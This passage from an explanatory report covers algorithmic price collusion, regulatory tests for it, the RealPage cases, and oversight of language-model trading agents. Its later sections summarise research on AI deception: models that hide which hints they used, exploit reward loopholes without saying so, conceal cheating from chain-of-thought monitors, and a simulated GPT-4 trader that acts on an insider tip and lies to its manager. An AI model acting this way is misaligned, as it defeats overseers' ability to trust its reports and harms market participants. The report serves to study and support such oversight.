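In a 2020 version of the research, Assad and the same co-authors reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. If the software had just been better at predicting demand, a lone adopter and a station with no competitors should also have gained. The pattern strongly suggests that the software weakened competition. It doesn't show how, because the researchers could see the stations' prices but not what the software had learned. The algorithms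 might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might just have stopped initiating them.

### Trading algorithms that hold back

Traders can also collude by trading less aggressively. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy it, but buying pushes the price up and reveals what the trader knows. If several traders know, each has a reason to buy quickly before the others do, but they would make more money in total if they all bought slowly.

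Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several informed traders used Q-learning. The other participants were "noise" traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored news about the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price. The informed traders made higher profits than they would have under competition, and they did so in two ways, depending on the market.

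When there was little random trading and prices reflected information poorly, the algorithms learned a trigger strategy in which each traded cautiously unless the price moved much further than expected. Such a move suggested that one of them had traded more aggressively to increase its own profit. All of them then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced all their profits.

When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning error the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive strategy makes $10 or loses $4 with equal probability, for an average of $3, while a cautious one always makes $2. An algorithm that tries the aggressive strategy and loses $4 may drop it and never learn that it earns more on average. If the algorithm makes $10 instead, it may overestimate the strategy, but it keeps using it and so corrects the estimate.

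In both cases, prices became less informative and trading became more expensive for others. But the researchers describe their work as a proof of concept, and all their informed traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these algorithms didn't have. That is a fair objection to the word, particularly for the learning error, but it doesn't reduce the harm to other investors.

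### Why anomaly detectors and explanations miss it

In 64% of the sessions run by Calvano and colleagues, each seller eventually settled on one price and kept charging it. In most of the other sessions, the sellers alternated between two sets of prices. Because these patterns are so regular, an anomaly detector would have little to flag.

The detector may also learn the high prices as normal. If it trains on a year in which both charger shops charged $10, it will give $10 a low anomaly score. The day one shop cut its price to $8 would get the highest score of the year, so the regulator would investigate competition instead of collusion. A detector trained on earlier data might flag the rise to $10, but higher costs can also raise prices. A better approach is to compare the market with similar markets where sellers don't use the software, as Assad and colleagues did, but this gets harder as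 more sellers adopt it.

Explaining one shop's software is unlikely to settle the matter either. An attribution would show that the rival's last price had a large influence on today's. A counterfactual would show that the shop would have charged $8 today if its rival had charged $8 yesterday. Both explanations would be accurate, but they would apply equally to an honest shop that matches its competitor's prices. The software's estimates are no more incriminating, because they show that cutting the price would reduce the shop's long-run profit by about $7, so keeping it at $10 is a sensible response to the rival. The same explanation would apply to the rival's software. The problem is visible only when someone examines the two programs together and notices that each keeps its price high because of how the other would respond to a cut.

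Language models can explain their pricing in words, but this doesn't solve the problem of detecting collusion. Lee and Park separately measured whether each model's written reasoning matched how it set prices and whether it matched the model's intentions. The most collusive model's reasoning revealed its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level. A stated intention to cooperate would be useful evidence that a Q-learning table could never supply, but a regulator can't count on getting it.

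### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand suspected algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market. Their own method for confirming punishment would work as such a test:

1. Copy both sellers' algorithms, including everything they have learned, and let them run until prices settle.
2. Force one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let its algorithm choose again.
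3. Record both prices until they settle.
4. Compare the forced seller's total profit with what it would have made without the cut.
5. Repeat with cuts of different sizes.

In the simulations, sellers that had settled at a price of 1.78 responded in much the same way to any price cut. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.55. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The seller forced to make the cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

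A competitive seller may also lower its price when a rival does, so the regulator needs to look at how far the price falls and how long it stays low. Small cuts give the clearest evidence of collusion. When the researchers forced a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers dropped to about 1.55, whereas a seller that was only matching its rival would have stopped at 1.74. The return to high prices also matters, since a competitive seller has no reason to lead prices back up after a brief price war.

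The regulator needs to test both algorithms together, because what they learn is specific to the pair. If it tested one against a standard opponent, the high prices might disappear, as they mostly did when Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms with new partners.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise broader objections to testing. Real pricing software takes in so many inputs that nobody could test more than a tiny share of the possible combinations. A firm could also hide collusion from the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' real emissions. They don't think reading the source code is a good alternative, because it is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network will behave.

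If the software is simple enough, a regulator could map all its pricing responses instead of relying on a limited choice of tests. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes recording the price each frozen algorithm would set after every possible pair of prices. With 15 possible prices, the map has 225 pairs, each with an arrow to the pair that would come next. When the algorithms collude, many paths tend to lead back to one high-priced pair through a few intermediate pairs, which are the stages of punishment and recovery. Measures of this shape were strongly correlated with the profit gain of Q-learning algorithms. The map would be far too large for software whose prices also depend on the weather, stock levels and 50 competitors.

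Neither method is designed to find high prices that don't depend on punishment, such as those that result from a learning error. To find these, a regulator needs to check whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently.

### Checking prices and sales for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that uses the seller's own records and doesn't require its code. It measures "calibrated regret", which is how much more the seller would have made, on average, by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. The calculation leaves rivals' prices as they were. In symbols,

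*R* = Σ_*p* max_*q* (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(*q*) − *u*ₜ(*p*)]

where *T* is the number of periods, *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit from price *p* in period *t*, and the inner sum covers the periods in which the seller charged *p*.

Suppose both charger shops charged $10 on 80 days and $8 on the other 20. For each price, the regulator looks for a better replacement:

- **$10 replaced by $8.** The shop would have made $120 instead of $100, a gain of $20 on each of 80 days, or $1,600.
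- **$8 replaced by $10.** The shop would have made $20 instead of $72, so $8 was the better price and the gain is zero.

The shop's regret is $1,600 / 100, or $16 a day. If both shops had charged $8 throughout, their regret would have been zero.

Hartline and colleagues consider a seller competitive if it does the best it can against the prices its rivals are charging now. Under this test, a shop cannot justify keeping its price up by saying that its rival would have responded to a cut, because the fear of a price war is what keeps colluding sellers from competing. A seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and known algorithms achieve this.

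#### What the seller has to record

The regulator can't see how many chargers a shop would have sold at $8 on a day when it charged $10. The shop therefore has to vary its prices at random and, in each period, record the probability of each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.

To estimate sales at a given price, the regulator divides the quantity sold at that price by the probability that the seller would charge it, and counts zero for days when the seller charged something else. Suppose a shop has a 10% chance of charging $8 on any day and sells 40 units when it does. Each $8 day then counts as 400. The shop charges $8 about one day in ten, so the average across all days is about 40, which matches its sales at that price.

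The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's costs. It calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. It then adds a margin for statistical error, and the seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level. The margin grows if the seller experiments too little, so a seller can't pass by withholding information.

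The number of periods that guarantees a reliable result is

*T* = 2 ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k*p̄/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, *r* is the target regret, π is the smallest probability of any price, and α is now the permitted chance of error. The formula measures sales as a share of the maximum, which is 40 chargers here. The charger shops would need about 12 million periods to distinguish a regret of $8 from one of $16 with 95% confidence, if each price has a probability of at least 10%. At one price a minute, this would take 23 years. Fewer periods may be enough in practice, but the researchers accept that the test suits busy online markets best.

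The original test required sellers to try every possible price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxed this requirement by having the regulator assume that a seller would have sold as much at an untried price as it did at the next lower price it used. This works well for a shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00, but it is less helpful when prices are far apart. If an honest charger shop never tried $10, the regulator would assume it could have made 24 sales at that price for a profit of $120, and the shop would fail the test. To avoid this, sellers would still have to experiment with prices.

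#### Errors in both directions

Some honest sellers would fail the test because their software is bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues accept this because better algorithms are readily available and firms have no good reason to use poor ones. A more serious problem is that the test assumes fixed costs. A fuel station's costs change constantly, so a regulator would have to adapt the test for fuel stations before using it.

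A colluding seller can pass if the regulator accepts too high a cost. For example, a charger shop sells 20 chargers at $10 and would sell 40 at $8 if its rival kept charging $10. If each charger costs *c* dollars, cutting the price to $8 would raise the shop's profit by 40(8 − *c*) − 20(10 − *c*), or 120 − 20*c*, dollars. The gain is $20 at the true cost of $5 but zero at a cost of $6, which would make the collusive price look competitive.

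The 2025 paper shows that this can happen without anyone lying. Two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the best competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. These algorithms had no memory of past prices, so they could not have been punishing each other, and a forced price cut would probably have revealed nothing. When the regret test used the first seller's true cost, the seller failed, with an estimated regret of 0.012 against an example threshold of 0.006. But if the regulator allowed for a cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. The paper recommends investigating the market to narrow the range of costs, much as grid operators do with gas prices. It also suggests that suppliers of pricing software could record the costs their customers enter.

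Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller could pass a simpler test, which checks only whether one fixed price would have earned more than the prices the seller used. Suppose a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, which the stricter test would detect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends making the stricter test a legal requirement, partly because regulators can apply it without seeing any code.

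### What law and settlements require of pricing software

In the United States, high prices that sellers reach just by watching each other are not illegal in themselves. The recent cases concern competitors giving private data to the same software company, which is easier to prove. The main case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents.

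RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting liability. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the settlement bars the company from marketing algorithms that use competitors' sensitive data less than a year old or related to active leases. It also requires the company to accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

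The landlords face similar limits. Greystar, one of the largest, agreed not to use algorithms that rely on competitors' sensitive data, and to accept a monitor if it uses other pricing software. A proposed judgment against another landlord, Willow Bridge, also covers software it develops itself. According to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, this software could not use private data from other companies or from other Willow Bridge properties.

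Renters brought their own case. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented homes priced with the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices. The court has approved the settlement, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

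States have also passed laws on algorithmic pricing. California banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and New York and Connecticut have their own rules. New Jersey passed laws in 2026 on rent-setting software and "surveillance pricing". Federal appeals courts disagree about when firms that share a pricing algorithm are liable. In 2026, the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels, deepening its disagreement with the Ninth Circuit.

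The limits on RealPage and the landlords mainly restrict which data the software may use. They would not have stopped the algorithms in Calvano's simulations, which used only their own profits and prices that any customer could see. To detect that kind of collusion, a regulator would need the power to copy and test both sellers' software, or a rule requiring sellers to vary their prices and record the probability of each price.

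## Language-model agents as investigators and traders

A language-model agent has far more freedom than the simulated sellers that Calvano and colleagues studied, which could only pick a price from a list. It is a language model connected to tools, such as a database or a trading account, and it carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Regulators have begun to develop such agents to investigate suspicious trading, and some investors already let them trade.

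These agents also write out reasons for their actions. Reasons in plain English are much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but they explain the actions only if they are true.

### The FCA's "first responder"

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is "exploring" agentic AI as a first responder in wholesale markets, where banks, funds and brokers trade, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June (*Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, 2026). An agent would take the first look at signs of trouble, to help the FCA tackle market abuse faster. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, gave more details in October (*Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the agent would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions and free the FCA's staff for more complex work.

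The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes the agent as still under development. The FCA is further along with a simpler use of language models, reviewing documents that firms send in. In its work programme for the year from April, the FCA (2026) said it had tested this successfully and would start rolling it out. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (2025) explains that the FCA also ran a three-month trial of surveillance technology in 2024, in which participants demonstrated language models that filtered out false alerts.

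Rathi said the FCA's data sets amount to a billion rows a day. The FCA receives 35 million transaction reports a day (Chambers, 2026, *Beyond the headlines*), so most of those rows must be something else, probably orders. Transaction reports cover completed trades, so they suit a search for insider dealing (trading on confidential information) but would not show a spoofer's cancelled orders. Insider dealing made up 82% of the 3,806 suspicious trading reports the FCA received in 2025 (Clarke, 2026, *Explainable AI in surveillance*).

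The data will also change from April 2028, when the FCA will cut the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 and stop collecting reports on currency derivatives. The FCA will have to make sure that its agent doesn't mistake the effects of these new reporting rules for changes in trading.

#### Who closes an alert

Rathi said the agent would work "alongside our supervisory judgement", which leaves open who may close an alert. The trade publication A-Team Insight points out that closing an alert gives an agent more authority than summarising it, even if the same model does both.

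Suppose the agent receives 1,000 alerts a day, passes 50 to staff and closes the other 950. If five of the closed alerts each day were real cases, staff wouldn't find out from the summaries of the 50 they received. They would have to check some of the closed alerts too. A random sample of 50 closed alerts a day would turn up a missed case about once every four days, enough to show within a month or two that the agent was closing alerts it shouldn't.

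A regulator that uses agents also has to decide how much suspicion justifies an inquiry. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance led by the FCA executive Sheldon Mills, recommended that the FCA adopt agents for supervision. According to National Law Review, it also warned that the FCA would need to set its tolerances and thresholds so that closer monitoring didn't discourage reasonable risk-taking. Agents make it easy to request explanations from small firms, which still have to pay someone to write them.

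### From a query to a written summary

Here is how an agent might handle one invented case. A company's share price jumps from £2.00 to £2.60 on a Thursday, when it announces a takeover. The agent then:

1. searches the transaction reports for accounts that bought the shares in the previous ten trading days;
2. compares each account's purchases with its own purchases over the past year;
3. checks which accounts sold after the announcement;
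4. searches the news and company records for an innocent reason to buy, or for a link between the buyer and the company;
5. writes a summary for a supervisor.

The summary is about one customer of a small broker:

| Statement in the summary | How a supervisor could check it |
|---|---|
| The account bought 40,000 shares at £2.00 on Tuesday and sold them at £2.60 on Thursday, for a gain of £24,000. | Look up the two transaction reports. |
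| The purchase was ten times the account's usual size. | Rerun the query, and check that no reports are missing or duplicated. |
| No public news explained the purchase. | Look at the list of sources searched. This can never be complete. |
| The account holder used to work for the company's lawyers. | Find the employment record, and make sure it isn't about someone else with the same name. |
| The trading is consistent with insider dealing. | No record can settle this, because the trading is also consistent with a lucky guess. |
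| The agent selected this account because of the size of the purchase. | The log shows which queries the agent ran, but not why it ranked this account first. |

Ordinary software could check the first two statements against the reports and reject the summary before anyone reads it if the figures don't match. That would leave the supervisor more time for the other statements. The fourth is the most dangerous, because it would turn a weak suspicion into a strong one, and a language model can easily mistake one person for another.

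A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. If a newspaper reported takeover rumours on Monday and 60 other accounts made unusually large purchases on Tuesday, the customer would look much less suspicious, but every sentence in the table except the third could still be true. The agent should therefore report how many other accounts met the same test, a number that software can also check.

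### Strategies that rewrite themselves

The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 followed one fixed rule, so the fund company could have tested the rule in advance. If a firm instead told an agent to make as much money as possible without losing more than £1 million in a day, and let it review its results each night and change its own code, the firm might not know what strategy the agent was using.

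A language-model trading agent could start manipulating a market without anyone intending it to. For example, if it learns that prices tend to move in its favour after it cancels large orders, it could start placing more orders that it intends to cancel, which is spoofing. According to Mondaq's *AI In Financial Services*, the FCA warned in a June 2026 report that current surveillance may miss new forms of manipulation that arise from the unintended behaviour of several agents.

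Most firms do not seem to give agents this much freedom yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These firms may not be typical of the sector. Private investors may be moving faster. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (2026) reports that at least ten brokers and software suppliers connected AI agents to clients' live accounts in the first half of 2026. In March, one of them, eToro, began letting investors delegate trades to their own agents.

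#### What a regulator could approve

In November 2026, the Indian regulator SEBI asked how to approve a strategy that rewrites itself. Under its February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors, the provider of an algorithm whose logic users can't see must register it again whenever that logic changes. An agent that changes its code every night would need a new registration every day. If approval took ten working days, the agent would have replaced each version before the exchange approved it.

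A regulator could approve one of three other things:

- **The limits.** The agent may change its strategy as it likes, but separate software caps its positions, losses, order sizes and cancellations. This would stop gross errors like Citigroup's. It would not stop manipulation on a small scale.
- **The method of change.** Each new version must pass a fixed set of tests before it trades. The danger is that the agent learns to pass the tests, particularly if it can see the results.
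- **A range of behaviour.** The firm describes how the strategy normally trades, and stops the agent if its trading moves too far from that description.

The last option depends on what the firm compares each version with. Suppose the agent cancels 40% of its orders when the regulator approves it, and the rate rises by one percentage point a night. If the firm retests only when the rate has changed by more than five points since the previous night, it never retests, even though the agent cancels 70% of its orders after 30 nights. Comparing each version with the approved one would trigger a retest on the sixth night. ESMA's warning that many small adjustments can add up applies even more to an agent that makes them without being asked.

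A combination of controls would probably work best. Limits are the most important, and the agent must have no way to change them. The firm should also save every version of the agent, because otherwise nobody could later tell which one placed a suspicious order. Algorithm identifiers would help only if they changed with each version.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. Suppliers have started to sell chains of thought as explanations. Clarke, who works for the surveillance company Global Relay, writes that its software uses a visible chain of thought to explain each alert.

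Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how faithful this text is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They worked as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that it used the hint.
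4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. One type of hint, the closest to an insider tip, stated that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude acknowledged this type 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so detail in an explanation is not a sign of honesty.

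In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These percentages affect how much a regulator can infer from an agent's explanations. Suppose an agent makes 200 trades, and a confidential tip influences half of them. If the agent acknowledges the tip in 25% of the trades it influenced, and never mentions it otherwise, 175 explanations omit the tip. The tip influenced 75 of those 175 trades, or 43%. An explanation that omits the tip should therefore lower the regulator's suspicion only from 50% to 43%. An explanation that mentions the tip is strong evidence that it influenced the trade.

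#### Evidence from a simulated trader

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 ran a simulated share portfolio for a firm that needed better results. A colleague passed on a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway. In its report to its manager, it usually gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends.

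In its private reasoning, the model discussed the tip and the need to hide it. Without this text, which was close to a confession, a regulator would have had only the false explanation in the report. So it matters which text a firm keeps. Some suppliers give their customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may leave out the most useful part.

#### When the reasoning is more reliable

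The hints in the Anthropic study were easy enough to use without writing anything down, as when a model copied a professor's answer. The evaluation group METR repeated the experiment with harder hints that the models had to work through in writing, and reported in 2025 that the models almost always acknowledged these hints. Similarly, a model's written reasoning may show a complicated trading plan but may not show a simple preference for one share over another.

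In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that chains of thought can be very useful for catching misconduct. They used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions and results. But when the researchers heavily penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it continued to cheat and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

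A trading firm's compliance department would naturally want an agent whose reasoning never mentions anything improper. But if the firm trains the agent to produce such reasoning, it may get the same trades with cleaner explanations. A regulator should therefore ask whether anyone trained the agent on how its reasoning looked, and treat that reasoning as much weaker evidence if they did.

Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested, so the exact percentages will be out of date. Lee and Park's newer study of pricing agents had broadly similar results. It also showed that a model's account of its own behavior can be accurate about its aims but wrong about its methods, so a single score for faithfulness would be of little use to a regulator.

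### IOSCO's toolkit

In May 2026, IOSCO published guidance for securities regulators on supervising AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes its three layers. The first sets out areas that may need attention. The second offers tools and sample questions on governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping. The third suggests indicators of how firms are using AI and ways to collect them. The guidance covers agents as well as older kinds of machine learning.

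The toolkit also distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The definitions in this table follow ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, and the examples are hypothetical:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | A person decides everything and AI plays no active part | A trader chooses and enters each order |
| Human-in-the-loop | AI acts, but a person approves each step | An agent proposes orders and a trader accepts or rejects them |
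| Human-on-the-loop | AI runs the process while a person watches and can step in | An agent trades while a trader watches its positions |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI acts without anyone reviewing it at the time | An agent trades overnight and the trader reads a report in the morning |

The company ipushpull says that no large financial institution lets agents take live trading risks at the last of the four levels. It sells software built around these levels, so it has an interest in regulators adopting them.

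A regulator should judge oversight by how long the person has for each decision, what they can see, and how often they reject something, rather than by the level alone. At Citigroup in 2022, the person who had to approve the basket of orders dismissed 711 warnings. A trader who has to approve 400 orders an hour has nine seconds for each, and would probably do more good watching the total position. A firm whose traders approve 99.9% of an agent's orders may have an excellent agent or inattentive traders. It could find out which by inserting a few deliberately bad orders in a test.

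#### Records and indicators

According to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026), the IOSCO toolkit mentions inventories of AI systems, logs of the outcomes they generate, and the explainability of their logic in connection with record-keeping. For an agent, an investigator would need the data the agent had seen, its instructions and the exact version of the model, as well as a log of outcomes.

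The indicators in IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) are examples that regulators can adapt. Regulators can collect the data through regular reporting, inspections, surveys and conversations with firms. Only a few authorities told IOSCO that they monitored anything in real time, and most of those that responded did not use AI in their own monitoring. SEBI's surveillance and the FCA's planned agent are therefore exceptions.

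Indicators of what an agent can do would be more useful than counts of firms that use AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed several to the Financial Stability Board, including the types of financial action an agent can start, the largest amount it can trade and how fast, the number of firms that use the same model, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. At Knight Capital, that time would have been at least 45 minutes. A firm could work out most of these indicators without understanding how its agent reasons.

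IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit is not binding on a firm unless the firm's own regulator adopts a rule based on it. According to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), IOSCO designed it to complement national rules, not replace them. The toolkit could still have some influence because IOSCO's 130 members oversee 99% of the world's capital markets, as one of its officials said on the Investment Association's podcast *IA talks AI*.

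### US and UK rules for agents

US banking regulators have long published guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2026, they replaced the 15-year-old SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. According to Clarke, the new guidance keeps the main requirements to document, validate and monitor models, but formally excludes generative and agentic AI. It says existing risk-management principles should still apply to them.

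This leaves a bank with detailed guidance for a conventional model that estimates a portfolio's risk, but only general principles for an agent that can trade the portfolio. The difference is partly justified, because the usual validation relies on a model giving the same answer to the same input, and many agents don't. For brokers, the gap is smaller than it looks, since the SEC's market access rule covers orders however a firm generates them.

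The UK regulator, the FCA, also relies on its existing rules, but applies them explicitly to agents. It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks they create and how to control them under stress. Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent. Rusu also said that firms should report near-misses as well as serious failures, according to The Paypers. Near-misses could be valuable because an agent that almost sends a disastrous order reveals a fault before anyone loses money.

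### Logs, reruns and stated reasons

Since an agent's explanation may be wrong, a regulator could ignore it and test what the agent does. Suppose an agent bought shares shortly before a merger and wrote that it did so because of an analyst's report. Its inputs that day included the report and a message about the merger. The regulator restores the agent to its state just before the purchase and runs it 100 times in each of three versions:

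| Inputs | Runs in which the agent buys |
|---|---|
| Everything it had that day | 90 |
| Without the analyst's report | 88 |
| Without the message about the merger | 10 |

The message made the difference, regardless of what the agent wrote. The test uses the same idea as rerunning an electricity auction without a suspicious offer. It does not require a theory of how the model works, and the firm can repeat it and dispute the result. The test does not show that anyone at the firm intended the agent to use the message.

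To rerun an agent's decisions, the regulator needs every input, the settings and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. The agent might also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. If it traded for hours, the market would have reacted differently to different orders, so the regulator can replay only its first few decisions with much confidence.

The regulator may also have too many inputs to test individually. Removing 200 inputs one at a time, at 100 runs each, would take 20,000 runs. If only one input was responsible, the regulator could find it in about eight rounds, or 800 runs, by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. This method fails when two inputs matter only in combination, or when either one would have been enough. In those cases, the agent's stated reasons are a sensible place to start. If its text mentions the merger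 even once, the regulator can remove that input first.

An agent's stated reasons can also point to evidence that a rerun can't supply. They may reveal a strategy's purpose, as JPMorgan's internal presentation did for its electricity bids. If they describe a plan to cancel orders after the price has moved, an investigator can search the order log for that pattern and look for the person who read the plan and let it continue.

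On the Investment Association's podcast, the host remarked that the people whom regulators supervise are black boxes too. Investigators already check a trader's explanation against orders, e-mails and phone records, and they can check an agent's explanation in the same way. Unlike with a human trader, they can also rerun an agent's decision with one e-mail removed, if the firm has kept what they need. Regulators should therefore require firms to keep the inputs, actions, model version and full reasoning text for every agent that trades, and to ensure that their suppliers keep old model versions available for as long as an investigation might take.
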